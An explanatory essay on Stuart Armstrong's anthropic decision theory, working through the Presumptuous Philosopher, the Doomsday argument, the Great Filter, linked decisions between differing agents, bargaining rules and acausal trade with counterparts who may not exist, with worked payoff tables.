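Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to SIA. In the version Armstrong uses, the universe has either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and nothing in physics favours either number. Physicists are about to run an experiment to find out which, and a philosopher tells them that the large universe is almost certainly the real one. It has 10²⁴ times as many observers, so by SIA the odds are 10²⁴ to one in its favour. Even if the experiment then pointed to the small universe, with a one in a billion chance of error, he would still think the large one about 10¹⁵ times more likely.

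The number of philosophers in his position matters. If each universe contained exactly one, he would be 10²⁴ times more likely to exist in the large universe but 10²⁴ times less likely to be the philosopher there, and the two effects would cancel out. Armstrong therefore puts one philosopher in the small universe and 10²⁴ in the large one.

Suppose each philosopher can pay £x for a ticket that pays £1 if the universe is large. They are identical, so either all of them buy or none do. Write N for 10²⁴. By the outsider's probabilities, a total utilitarian expects to gain

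1/2 × N(1 − x) − 1/2 × x,

which is positive at any price below £N/(N + 1), a hair's breadth under £1. He bets at a trillion trillion to one, just as SIA would have him do, but he need not think that the large universe is likely. If it is real, all N linked bets pay. If it isn't, only one person loses. Armstrong finds this no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility with huge stakes and tiny probabilities, though plenty of people find those cases strange too.

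A selfish philosopher, according to Armstrong, bets at even odds. He doesn't care what the others win, so he gains 1 − x in the large universe, loses x in the small one, and pays up to £1/2. But this is true only of the psychologically selfish agent, who counts whoever exists in the small universe as himself. The physically selfish philosopher cares about one particular man. Any of N men could have been the only philosopher in the small universe, so the chance that it would have been him is 1/N. Buying is worth

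1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × 1/N × x

to him, and he pays up to £N/(N + 1), exactly like the total utilitarian. He can't explain this by pointing to the other winners, because he is indifferent to them. He bets this way because he has almost nothing at stake in a universe that would almost certainly not have contained him, which is very close to SIA's own reasoning. For one of Armstrong's two kinds of egoist, then, the presumptuous behaviour is still there, without the altruism that was supposed to make sense of it.

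### The Doomsday argument

SSA favours small populations. Suppose that 100 billion humans have lived so far, and that other evidence makes an eventual total of 200 billion or 200 trillion equally likely. If the reference class is all humans, the chance of having one's own place in the birth order is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and a thousand times smaller on the second. The probability of the larger total therefore falls from 1/2 to about 1/1,000, which is the Doomsday argument. Under SIA, this shift is cancelled exactly, because the larger total also includes a thousand times as many people one might have been.

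Armstrong applies ADT to an agent's choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if event X happens, and the other pays £1 if event Y happens. X has probability p and would ensure humanity's survival. If X happens, there will be Ω humans in total (here the whole population, not just bystanders); if it doesn't, there will be a smaller number, ω. Y is independent of X and also has probability p, but it has no effect on survival.

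A total utilitarian is indifferent between them. For an average utilitarian, a pound adds 1/Ω to the average in a population of Ω. The X coupon pays only when the population is large, so it is worth p/Ω. The Y coupon may pay in either population, so it is worth

p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω],

which is always more. If p is 1/2 and the two populations are 200 trillion and 200 billion, the Y coupon is worth about 500 times as much as the X coupon. She would turn down £500 on X for £1 on Y.

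She gives humanity's survival the same probability as everyone else does, though anyone who mistook her for a total utilitarian would conclude that she thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed. She prefers the Y coupon because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people, which is why Armstrong calls the result a quirk of her preferences. The calculation involves no copies or linked decisions, and she knows exactly who she is.

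In an earlier post, *Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong made the same point about saving. Each generation can consume a resource or leave it to the next, which will get r times as much out of it. The next generation exists with probability p, and the number of humans who have ever lived grows by a factor of q with each generation. A total utilitarian saves the resource if pr is above 1, but an average utilitarian saves it only if pr is above q. If p is 0.8 and q is 1.2, the total utilitarian needs a return above 25% and the average utilitarian needs one above 50%, although they agree about the risk of extinction.

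Armstrong's *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* (2018) treats two more of SSA's paradoxes in this way. In the first, Adam and Eve want to sleep together but do not want a child, who would be the ancestor of billions. Under SSA, they should consider pregnancy almost impossible, since it would make them exceptionally early humans. An average utilitarian couple would also take the risk, but because their pleasure would be averaged over only two people if there were no pregnancy, while their regret over a pregnancy would be averaged over billions.

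In the second, a world government fears bursts of gamma rays that would be painful but not fatal, so it resolves to create an enormous number of extra people if the bursts come. Under SSA, this resolution makes the bursts less likely, as if by telekinesis. An average utilitarian government might make the same resolution because the extra people would lower the average pain. That motive at least makes sense, but the extra people wouldn't make the bursts hurt anyone less. Armstrong attributes such results to the weirdness of average utilitarianism.

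### Widening the average

In the coupon problem, adding bystanders to the average raises an average utilitarian's price from £1/2 towards £2/3. The philosopher's odds can change far more. Suppose he averages over the philosophers and B bystanders who exist whichever universe is real. If he buys the ticket, the average falls by x/(1 + B) in the small universe and rises by N(1 − x)/(N + B) in the large one. He will therefore bet on the large universe at odds of up to

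N(1 + B)/(N + B)

to one. With no bystanders the odds are even. With a trillion of them the odds are about a trillion to one, and as B grows they approach N to one. If he instead averages over everyone in whichever universe is real, the odds are even again, because one observer in a trillion is a philosopher in both.

As with the coupon, SSA gives the same odds when its reference class consists of the philosophers and the B bystanders. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, points out that enough outsiders can make SSA as presumptuous as SIA, and considers it ad hoc to rely on them to avoid SSA's problems. He also complains that nobody can really say what a reference class is supposed to represent. An average utilitarian can at least say that her average represents the people she cares about, but few people have thought about whether they care about a trillion strangers who would exist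 in any case.

### Infinite populations

SIA multiplies the probability of each world by the number of observers in it, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. The total is the expected number of observers, and if it is infinite, the division fails. This can happen even if every possible world has finitely many observers. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of a world with 2 observers, a 1/4 chance of one with 4, a 1/8 chance of one with 8, and so on. Each world adds 1 to the expected number, so the total is infinite and SIA's probabilities are undefined.

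If some of the possible worlds are infinite, SIA (at least in what Carlsmith considers its best version) implies certainty that one of them is real, but doesn't determine which. In Carlsmith's example, God tosses a coin and creates an infinite line of people. If it lands tails, everyone gets a red jacket. If it lands heads, only one person in every million does, and the rest get blue. Someone who finds herself in a red jacket would surely like to conclude that the coin landed tails. But SIA requires multiplying both probabilities by infinity, and SSA requires dividing infinity by infinity, so neither gives an answer. SSA could use a count of the people inside an ever larger sphere instead, but then the answer would depend on where they are standing.

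ADT doesn't multiply probabilities by numbers of observers. Armstrong holds that it works as usual with infinitely many observers if the agents' utilities are bounded or if there are finitely many options. The first condition is sufficient, since a bounded utility has a finite expected value however many people there are. The second seems insufficient. Suppose the worlds of 2, 4, 8 and more observers, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, are numbered in order, and everyone is offered a coupon for 50p that pays £1 if the number of their world is even. A total utilitarian has only two options, to buy or to refuse. But the first world contributes 1/2 × 2 × (−50p) = −50p to the expected value of buying, the second contributes +50p, the third −50p, and so on, so the sum does not converge. An average utilitarian who cares only about the copies can value the coupon. The even-numbered worlds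 have a total probability of 1/3, so she pays up to 33p.

Total utilitarians can also face problems when the numbers are finite. Carlsmith notes that it is easy to invent hypotheses whose populations grow faster than their plausibility shrinks, such as a civilisation that devotes all its computers to simulating one person's present experience over and over. Someone who uses SIA may end up believing in worlds like these. A total utilitarian who follows ADT may have to bet as if she believed in them, even if she doesn't.

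### Where the aliens are

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation when there are so many stars. One possible answer is a "Great Filter", an obstacle that stops nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. The researcher Katja Grace has argued that SIA places the filter in humanity's future, because a late filter allows far more civilisations to reach humanity's present stage.

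Armstrong's earlier post turns this into a decision problem in which an early filter and a late one are equally likely. If the filter was early, humanity is alone; if it is late, there are M civilisations at humanity's stage, and each has a probability p of being destroyed. A civilisation can spend C to protect itself, and its survival is worth V. If it considers only itself, it should do so when C is below pV/2. A total utilitarian who expects the others to decide as she does should do so when C is below pV × M/(M + 1). If M is large, she will spend up to almost twice as much, which is about what she would spend if she were sure that the filter is late.

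The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), by Tristan Cook, applies the same approach in much more detail. "Grabby" civilisations expand at a good fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they occupy. Cook starts with probability distributions for eight unknowns, such as the number of very unlikely steps on the way to intelligent life and the longest time a planet can stay habitable. He then accounts for when humanity appeared and for the absence of visible grabby civilisations.

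For a total utilitarian who follows ADT, Cook weights each world by its prior probability, the number of copies of the decision-maker whose civilisations will become grabby, and the resources each such civilisation would control. For an average utilitarian, he also divides by the resources of all grabby civilisations. He calls the results wagers rather than probabilities. The table shows how much weight each approach gives to humanity being alone in the observable universe, starting from three views of how easily life arises. The reference class for SSA is observers in civilisations that have not become grabby.

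| Starting view | SIA | ADT, total utilitarian | SSA | ADT, average utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life arises easily | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 64% | 70% |
| Middle | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 85% | 89% |
| Life is rare | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 92% | 94% |

A total utilitarian should therefore plan for neighbours, and an average utilitarian should mostly plan on having none. The second result reverses if planets around red dwarfs, stars that live much longer than the Sun, can definitely support advanced life. The bets also depend on what the neighbours would be like. In the Center on Long-Term Risk model, a total utilitarian who is worried enough about war between civilisations should act as if there were no others, and an average utilitarian who expects very beneficial trade should act as if there were many.

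Lukas Finnveden had already reached the total utilitarian result in 2019, in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. A comment on that post describes a case in which SIA and a total utilitarian's ADT give different weights to two theories. On the first theory, Earth is certain to have life and no other planet has any. On the second, every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first by two to one, because it makes the existence of people on Earth twice as likely. The total utilitarian gives far more weight to the second, because her decision may be linked to those of agents who reason as she does but live on planets very different from Earth.

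### Has the puzzle only moved into ethics?

Some readers of Armstrong's 2018 post thought he had changed the subject. One objected that a theory of anthropics should not depend on anyone's morality. Another observed that betting on doom is different from believing in it, and that the original Doomsday argument is about belief and does not involve averages or totals.

A third commenter defended ADT with an example without copies. Agent A guesses how a fair coin landed. A gets $100 for correctly guessing heads, but if A correctly guesses tails, two other people get $100 each. The right guess depends on A's values, so ADT can't be faulted for making the right bet depend on values too. This seems a good answer to the first reader but not to the second, because A knows that the probability of heads is 1/2 without consulting any values, whereas people disagree about what the philosopher should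 believe.

Carlsmith presses this second objection and doesn't think bets can settle the matter. As with the man and his umbrella, someone may refuse an even bet that his sandwich is poisoned just because money is of little use to a dying man. In Carlsmith's view, whether the universe contains countless copies of oneself is a question of fact, and people often have to answer such questions before they can decide how to bet. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* similarly suggests that such beliefs may rest on basic principles of reasoning and need no support from decisions.

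Carlsmith favors SIA, and he supports it with two cases that involve no bets, adapted from Armstrong's early work. In the first, God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and tosses a coin. An hour later he kills the nine in blue if the coin landed heads, or the one in red if it landed tails. A survivor should think there is a 10% chance that her jacket is red, and therefore that the coin landed heads. In the second case, God creates only the person in red if the coin lands heads, and only the nine in blue if it lands tails. SIA again gives 10%, but SSA gives 50%. Carlsmith doesn't see why it should matter whether God kills the missing people or never creates them. Armstrong once agreed, but later changed his mind for decision-theoretic reasons.

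If Carlsmith is right about these cases, the Presumptuous Philosopher is applying the same reasoning to larger numbers. Carlsmith grants that the philosopher's conclusion is a bad result for SIA, but thinks it may be worth accepting because SSA's results are worse. ADT shows that someone can bet like the philosopher, or like a believer in the Doomsday argument, without sharing their beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are mistaken. Someone who worries about the Doomsday argument because she accepts SSA still has the same reason to worry.

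## Linked decisions between agents who are not copies

Sleeping Beauty can expect her other self to pay whatever she pays, because the two are identical. Ada and Bruno want different things and live in different universes, so Ada needs some other reason to expect Bruno to decide as she does.

Two agents can behave alike without their decisions being linked. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, points out that Beauty and a man in the street will both pick up a £20 note if they see one. If Beauty left hers on the ground, her copy would leave one too, but the man would still pick his up. To avoid a long argument about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, Armstrong treats the agents as deterministic programs that know their own code. Such a program could include an instruction to assume that any identical program will give the same output on the same input,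 and to choose accordingly. Two programs with this instruction will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and their assumption will be true.

A tiny difference between two agents can break the link between their decisions. Suppose programs A and B are identical, except that A has an extra line telling it to cooperate if it concludes that the two would behave alike. A can correctly reach that conclusion as long as it doesn't act on it. If A cooperates because of the conclusion, B will still defect, making the conclusion false.

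### The brand

In the 2017 revision, Armstrong imagines a mystical brand that compels everyone who has it to cooperate with each other. Two people in Lewis's separate rooms would both want it, because each gets a million dollars if both have the brand and a thousand if either lacks it. In a larger group, someone might hope to stay unbranded and benefit from everyone else's cooperation. A brand that took effect only once the whole group had it would remove that temptation.

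Suppose that all these people have a common ancestor who cares how well they do. She would want them all to take the brand, for much the same reason that Beauty on Sunday wants both her later selves to buy a cheap coupon. The brand raises what two descendants in Lewis's rooms collect between them from $2,000 to $2 million. Even an ancestor with a favourite would agree, since the favourite's own share rises from $1,000 to $1 million. The descendants don't have to be copies of each other or share any goals.

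There are no such brands, but people can sometimes commit themselves in advance, or build machines that will carry out a decision for them. Derek Parfit's stranded hitchhiker shows why this can be useful. He promises to reward a driver for taking him to town, but both are selfish and know that he will have no reason to pay once he gets there, so the driver leaves him to die. If he could bind himself to pay, he would live. Armstrong's 2011 version therefore counts such commitments among an ADT agent's decisions. Ada, however, cannot show Bruno what she has committed herself to, and he cannot even judge her face to face, as the driver can the hitchhiker, so they need a method that works by reasoning alone.

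### Beliefs that make themselves true

A linking is any restriction on two agents' joint decisions, such as "we will decide alike" or "we will decide oppositely". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to decide in a way that makes it true.

If Lewis's two people both believe that they will decide alike, each has only two outcomes to compare. Each gets a million if both leave the thousand, and a thousand if both take it. Each therefore leaves the thousand, so they do decide alike.

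Suppose instead that both agents believe they will make opposite choices. Each reasons that if she leaves the $1,000, the other will take it and she will get nothing, but if she takes it, the other will leave it and she will get $1,001,000. Both therefore take the $1,000, so their belief was false.

| What both believe | Leaving is worth | Taking is worth | What both do | Belief true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
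| We will decide alike | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Leave it | Yes |
| We will decide oppositely | $0 | $1,001,000 | Take it | No |
| The other will choose as if our decisions were independent | $0 | $1,000 | Take it | Yes |

The belief "We will decide oppositely" is also self-refuting in the coupon problem. A non-indexical Beauty who held it would expect exactly one purchase after tails whatever she did, so her choice would matter only after heads, when the coupon loses money. She and her copy would therefore both refuse, which contradicts the belief.

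The last row of the table is Armstrong's account of CDT. Someone who chooses as if the decisions were independent takes the thousand dollars. If both people expect this of each other, both take the money and their expectations are correct. A causal theorist therefore can't object that ADT agents rely on a belief that is true only because they hold it, since her own belief is true for the same reason. Agents with her belief each get a thousand dollars instead of the million they would get with the ADT agents' belief.

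This doesn't refute Lewis, though. Two exact copies who follow CDT will both take the thousand even if they are certain, correctly, that they will decide alike. Agents get the million by using the link between their decisions as a premise, so that each compares only the outcomes the link allows. Lewis refused to reason this way even about exact copies.

Under the full definition of ADT, an agent is willing to implement a self-confirming linking (that is, accept it as a premise of its reasoning) with any other agent that would do the same. It then maximises its expected utility given that linking, using the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds. For identical Beauties, this gives the same coupon prices as before. An ADT agent facing a committed causal theorist has no cooperative linking to implement, so it takes the thousand.

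The 2011 version describes how a program could test whether its decision is linked to another program's. The program assumes that the decisions are linked and that both programs know this, then works out what each would choose. If the choices match and the other program runs the same test, the first program accepts the linking.

Some pairs of agents do not have linked decisions. Suppose that some of the presumptuous philosophers are total utilitarians and the rest are selfish, in the sense that makes them bet at even odds. If tickets cost 90p, the utilitarians will buy and the selfish ones will refuse, even if they all start out believing that they will decide alike. A utilitarian can therefore count the other utilitarians' winnings as results of his own decision, but not the selfish philosophers' winnings.

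### A coupon in an attractive colour

Armstrong slightly changes the coupon problem to show how decisions can be linked between agents who differ. The women are non-indexical, but each has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. Neither cares whether the other enjoys it.

Suppose the women believe they will decide alike. A woman who doesn't care about the colour expects to gain 1 − 3x/2 by buying at £x, as before. A woman who likes the colour expects to gain 5p more.

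| Price | Gain if she is indifferent to the colour | Gain if she likes it | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60p | +10p | +15p | Both buy |
| 68p | −2p | +3p | Only a woman who likes the colour buys |
| 75p | −12.5p | −7.5p | Both refuse |

The belief that they will decide alike is self-confirming at 60p and at 75p, because at those prices they decide alike whatever their tastes. It is not self-confirming at 68p, because they decide differently if their tastes differ, which happens half the time. Armstrong therefore has them accept only that they will decide alike if the price is below £2/3 or above £2/3 + 5p. This more limited belief is always self-confirming.

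Between those prices, neither woman buys. Because she can't assume their decisions are linked, each woman counts only her own coupon, which is worth 1/2 − x. At 68p that is a loss of 18p, or 13p if she likes the colour. The two women therefore decide alike in this range, but only because neither assumes they will. If both assumed it, a woman who liked the colour would buy and a woman who didn't would refuse.

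Armstrong's upper limit is slightly too high. It would be right if a woman who likes the colour got 5p from every coupon that either of them bought. If she counts only the 5p from her own, her expected gain is 1 − 3x/2 + 0.05, which is positive only when x is below 70p, so that should be the limit. His linking still confirms itself, but it is slightly more cautious than necessary.

He would like to extend cooperation into the gap, and asks in a footnote whether the women should decide before or after they discover their tastes. The timing matters, as the rule "buy only if you like the colour" shows at 68p. Before a woman knows her taste, she expects an average of half a purchase after heads and one after tails. The cause loses 1p on average, but she has a half chance of 5p of pleasure, so the rule is worth 1.5p to her. Suppose she then finds that she likes the colour, and still gives the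 coin even odds. After heads she loses 68p. After tails she gains 32p, and the other woman adds 16p on average, since she buys only half the time. Her expected loss is 10p, which the pleasure of the colour reduces to 5p, so she now has reason to break a rule that was worth adopting beforehand.

### Too many true beliefs

Identical agents have nothing to negotiate about, because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense if both follow the same strategy. Agents who differ may disagree about how to link their decisions. At 68p, a woman who likes the colour would want both women bound to buy, while one who doesn't would want both bound to refuse.

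Ada and Bruno have the same problem on a larger scale. If each works all year for the other, Ada gets three statues and Bruno gets three gardens. But they could also accept the linking "Ada gives half her year and Bruno gives all of his, or neither gives anything". Ada would then get 3.5 statues and Bruno 1.5 gardens, which is more than the one that each could make alone. Bruno would prefer the reverse. Each of these linkings is self-confirming if both accept it.

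Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This is a shared belief about everyone's actions under which no player expects to do better by acting differently, when each treats her own action as evidence about the others'. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no player can do better by changing only her own choice. Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. It is supported by each player's belief that if she departs from that outcome, the others will fall back on the Nash equilibrium. Treutlein admits that it is too restrictive to assume that all the players share one such belief, unless they interact repeatedly or simulate each other.

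Decisions can also be linked when the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) examines a prisoner's dilemma in which each player picks one of twelve programs to play for it. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, but the equilibria between programs fall into three groups, including one in which the programs always cooperate and another in which they both cooperate with probability 11/18.

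ADT has no rule for choosing among self-confirming linkings. Armstrong notes that many are better for everyone than the causal theorist's, but that there may be none that everyone likes best. Bargaining theory offers several rules, which can pick different linkings. Suppose Bruno's stone is harder than he thought, so in a year he can make one garden or only two statues. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains over no deal. Here, each works entirely for the other, which gives Ada two statues and Bruno three gardens. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could gain if the other worked only for them. Ada then keeps a ninth of her year for statues, and they end up with about 2.11 statues and 2.67 gardens. If Ada insists on the second rule and Bruno on the first, they accept no common linking, and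 Ada is left with one statue and Bruno with one garden.

Armstrong proposed his own rule in 2013. In *Gains from trade*, a galactic republic bargains with a slug that may own one leaf. He sets each side's utility to 0 for no deal and to 1 for full control of the other's decisions, then has both maximise the sum. The republic's slight interest in a leaf counts for as much as the slug's interest in a galaxy, so the republic gets nearly everything, as one would expect given its power. Wei Dai pointed out that if two people both value resources in proportion to the amount, and one owns slightly more, the richer one gets everything. Armstrong accepted that a party can lose by such a deal, but argued that someone who doesn't know whom they will meet should expect to gain from the rule on average. Treutlein thinks a rule should leave everyone better off than no deal, which seems right for agents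 that nobody can force to take part. He suggests that they might independently settle on the Nash solution.

Agents may not need to agree on a rule. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that an agent should accept less than it considers its fair share only if the other side also gets less than the agent considers fair for them. If Bruno can work out that Ada will keep her ninth of a year, he could still give her 94% of his year. She would get 1.99 statues, just under the two he considers fair, and he would get about 2.73 gardens. Ada gains nothing by insisting on her rule, and both do far better than with no deal.

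The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* has a more modest guarantee for agents who can read each other's code. Without agreeing on a bargaining solution, they can avoid outcomes that are worse for all of them than every efficient outcome, such as mutual annihilation when both would rather give in. This wouldn't ensure that Ada and Bruno trade. If they don't trade, Ada has one statue and Bruno has one garden, but some efficient outcomes leave Bruno with no gardens, so the guarantee doesn't rule out their failing to trade.

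### Probable links, and why the advice is practical

Armstrong also leaves open what to do when a linking is likely but not certain. In 2011 he expected ADT to handle this like any other uncertainty. By 2017 he saw complications, because the probability that a linking holds depends on which linking the agents choose, and they may prefer different linkings.

The uncertainty is easier to handle if the agents have already settled on a bargain. Treutlein divides the other players into those who reason similarly enough to cooperate and those whose choices are independent, and finds that doubt about which group a player belongs to reduces the weight that player gets. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents who see only a single number for how similar they are can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents who see each other's full source code. In its experiments,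 agents learned to cooperate using simple machine-learning methods. However, this approach requires someone to give the agents that number, which nobody can do for Ada.

Armstrong calls this part of his theory practical, not normative. He claims only that agents who want to cooperate with others of the same kind can benefit from accepting cooperative linkings, not that a rational agent must accept them. The stronger claim would be hard to defend, because the causal theorist's linking is also self-confirming, and someone who relies on it believes nothing false. The advice is also of little use to an agent with no suitable partners. Ada gains from it only if Bruno accepts the same linking, and she has to guess whether he accepts any linking and, if so, which one.

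## Trade with a counterpart who may not exist

Unlike Ada, who assumed that Bruno existed, the woman in the incubator can't assume that there is a woman in the other room. A small change to the coupon problem is enough to make her decision a trade with this possible counterpart.

### From coupons to gifts

This case uses the same incubator and coin, but the women are offered a trade instead of coupons. Each woman can pay £c to have the machine give £1 to the other woman, if there is one. After heads there is only one woman, and she loses £c if she pays. After tails the two women decide alike, so if they pay, each loses £c and receives £1, for a net gain of £(1 − c).

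Buying a coupon for £c has the same payoffs as giving. The worlds, the possible linked decisions and each woman's utilities are also the same, so by Armstrong's principle of irrelevant inside details, a woman should give whenever she would buy the coupon. A psychologically selfish woman gives if c is below 1/2, and a physically selfish woman gives if c is below 2/3. If c is 60p, giving loses the psychologically selfish woman 10p on average and earns the physically selfish woman 5p on average.

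A selfish woman who follows CDT never gives. In the coupon problem she was willing to buy because her own coupon paid her. Here her payment only benefits someone else, so she is better off keeping her money whatever the other woman does. She would keep it even if she were certain that the other woman existed.

A selfish woman who follows EDT and updates her probabilities treats her own payment as evidence that the other woman, if she exists, is paying too. How much she will give therefore depends on how likely she thinks it is that the other woman exists.

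| Selfish agent | Gives if c is below |
|---|---|
| ADT, psychologically selfish | 1/2 |
| ADT, physically selfish | 2/3 |
| EDT, halfer | 1/2 |
| EDT, thirder | 2/3 |
| CDT, halfer or thirder | Never gives |

A total utilitarian who follows ADT also gives up to 2/3, but her gift isn't really a trade, because she would make it even if she could get nothing back. If she also updates, the amount she should give depends on whether updating counts the copies twice. Suppose the machine lets only the woman in Room 1 pay. If c is 40p, her payment loses 40p after heads and produces a net 60p after tails, so a total utilitarian would still want her to make it. A selfish woman would not, because her only reason to give in the original case was that she expected to receive something if the other woman reasoned as she did.

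### Staples and paperclips

Armstrong connected trade to anthropics in a 2015 post, *Acausal trade barriers*. He wrote that acausal trade still confused him, so he replaced it with something he understood better, "an anthropic decision problem". An AI called Clippy wants paperclips, and another called Stapley wants staples. Each can make either one of the items it wants or ten of the items the other wants. They cannot affect each other, both use anthropic decision theory, and they are identical except for their goals and locations. Either both cooperate or both defect, so each cooperates because it gets ten of the items it wants if both cooperate and only one if both defect.

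In that example, both AIs are almost certain to exist. If Clippy thinks Stapley exists with probability q, cooperating is worth 10q paperclips and defecting is worth one, so Clippy should cooperate if q is above 1/10. As q falls towards 1/10, cooperation becomes less valuable, but Clippy still makes all ten staples because it has no option to make only some of them. An agent that can choose how much to give will give less as its counterpart becomes less likely to exist, and so will the counterpart.

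### Double decrease

In 2017, Armstrong worked this out in a series of short posts, also called *Acausal Trade*. His model has N rooms. The agent in each room exists with some probability and has its own utility function. It can act only in its own room, where it can give up some of its utility to raise the utility of others. The agents never interact, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the other agents want.

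The posts that set out this model assume functional decision theory (FDT) and do not apply ADT by name. Under FDT, which is closely related to UDT, an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere that procedure runs. ADT and FDT are also closely related, since Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of both UDT and FDT.

Armstrong left several difficulties out of the model. He assumed a finite number of rooms, since it isn't clear how to rank outcomes when there are infinitely many. He treated the utility functions as directly comparable, so that a deal is fair if both sides gain equally. He also excluded any deal that agents might have made before they existed.

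In the simplest case, there are two agents, and each finds it harder to help the other the more it has already done. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, the next small increase takes x times as much of its own utility, so it loses y²/2 by raising the other's utility by a total of y. If both agents are sure to exist, each should raise the other's utility by 1. Each then loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

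Now suppose that each agent, knowing that it exists itself, gives the other a probability q of existing. If both follow a rule of giving y, each expects to gain

qy − y²/2,

which is largest when y = q. Each agent then gives q, pays q²/2 and has a probability q of receiving q in return, so its expected gain is q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

| Chance the other exists | Each gives | Cost of giving | Expected receipts | Expected gain | Expected gain if both still gave 1 |
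|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.4 |

Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". When q falls from 1 to 0.1, the counterpart is ten times less likely to exist, and if it does exist it gives only a tenth as much, because it has the same doubts. The expected gain is therefore a hundred times smaller. The agents are right to cut back, because if they kept giving as much as before, they would do worse than without trading, as the last column shows.

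Doubt about any other requirement of a trade has the same effect. For example, the other agent might exist but not trade, or the two agents might fail to agree on terms.

The double decrease also depends on how the agents value worlds in which they don't exist. Armstrong derives it by assuming that each utility function counts only if the agent that holds it exists. The physically selfish Sleeping Beauty treated a world containing only Snow White the same way. There would be no double decrease if the agents were bound by a deal made before anyone knew who would exist.

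### How much depends on the costs

The size of the decrease depends on how quickly the returns from helping diminish. Treutlein reproduces Armstrong's result using the square-root returns from his toy model and a very large number of agents of two types with different goals. Each agent thinks its own type is more common, and the types settle on the Nash bargaining solution. The gains from trade then fall roughly with the square of the probability that an agent gives to the other type.

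They fall much more slowly if the value produced for a goal grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Treutlein takes this case from Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", an imagined future with resources so vast that securing the gains from cooperation matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share. The table uses Treutlein's formulas to show the gain from trade at three levels of belief in the other type, as a percentage of what an agent could expect without trading.

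| Chance that another agent is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9.4% |

In the bottom row, an agent with square-root returns spends only about 1% of its resources on the other type's goal, while an agent with logarithmic returns spends 10%. The logarithmic agent gives up very little by doing so, and the tenth of its billion units that goes to the other goal still produces 89% of the value that the whole billion would.

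Armstrong's hundredfold drop comes from the cost curve he chose for his illustration, so the double decrease doesn't hold for acausal trade in general. But even in the logarithmic case, the gain falls faster than the probability, dropping to about a tenth when the probability falls to a fifth.

### More counterparts

When everyone knows the size of a trading network, making it smaller doesn't cause a double decrease. Suppose three agents are all sure to exist and each can help both of the others on the same terms as before. Each agent gives up 1/2 twice and receives 1 twice, so it gains 1. With n counterparts who are all sure to exist, each agent gains n/2, so halving the number of counterparts only halves the gain.

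Armstrong had first assumed that a known smaller network would show the effect too. It does if the agents' goals have synergies, so that one action can serve several goals with fewer resources than separate actions would need. Each agent who leaves then also means that helping those who remain takes more resources.

If the n counterparts each exist with probability q, the expected gain is nq²/2. Ten counterparts with a one in ten chance of existing therefore give an expected gain of 0.05, compared with 0.5 from one who certainly exists, even though the expected number of counterparts is the same. It would take a hundred such counterparts to match the gain from the one, or a million if each had a one in a thousand chance.

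### Does it matter how the agent reasons about its own existence?

Armstrong remarks in passing that his argument is robust to different kinds of anthropic reasoning, because it depends only on what happens as q varies. That is true if q is the probability the agent ends up with. But SIA and SSA can lead to different values of q, and a change in the outsider's probability doesn't always affect both values in the same way.

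Armstrong (2021) argues in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence* that if there could only ever be one of each agent, SIA amounts to treating one's own existence as ordinary evidence. If Ada and Bruno each exist with probability q, independently of each other, Ada's existence is no evidence about Bruno's, so she should assign probability q to his existence.

If Ada's existence and Bruno's are not independent, hers is evidence about his. The posts in *Acausal Trade* allow for this by starting from the probability that both agents exist. If Ada and Bruno could never both exist, she has no reason to give him anything, however likely his existence seemed to an outsider. The incubator is an intermediate case. Sleeping Beauty exists with a probability of 3/4, and both women exist with a probability of 1/2. If Sleeping Beauty knows her name, the chance that Snow White also exists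 is therefore (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3, which is the probability under SIA.

The result under SSA depends on the reference class. Suppose Ada and Bruno exist independently and are the only members of the class. If both exist, SSA gives Ada only a half chance of being Ada, so learning that she is Ada counts against that world. The probability that Bruno exists becomes

q/(2 − q),

which is 1/3 when q is 1/2 and about 0.05 when q is 0.1. If the class also contains a great many bystanders who exist in any case, the answer returns almost to q.

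With Armstrong's cost curve, an SSA reasoner with the small reference class gives less than an SIA reasoner. When q is small, she gives about half as much and expects about a quarter of the gain. But her expected gain is still roughly proportional to the square of q, so the double decrease still occurs, as Armstrong thought.

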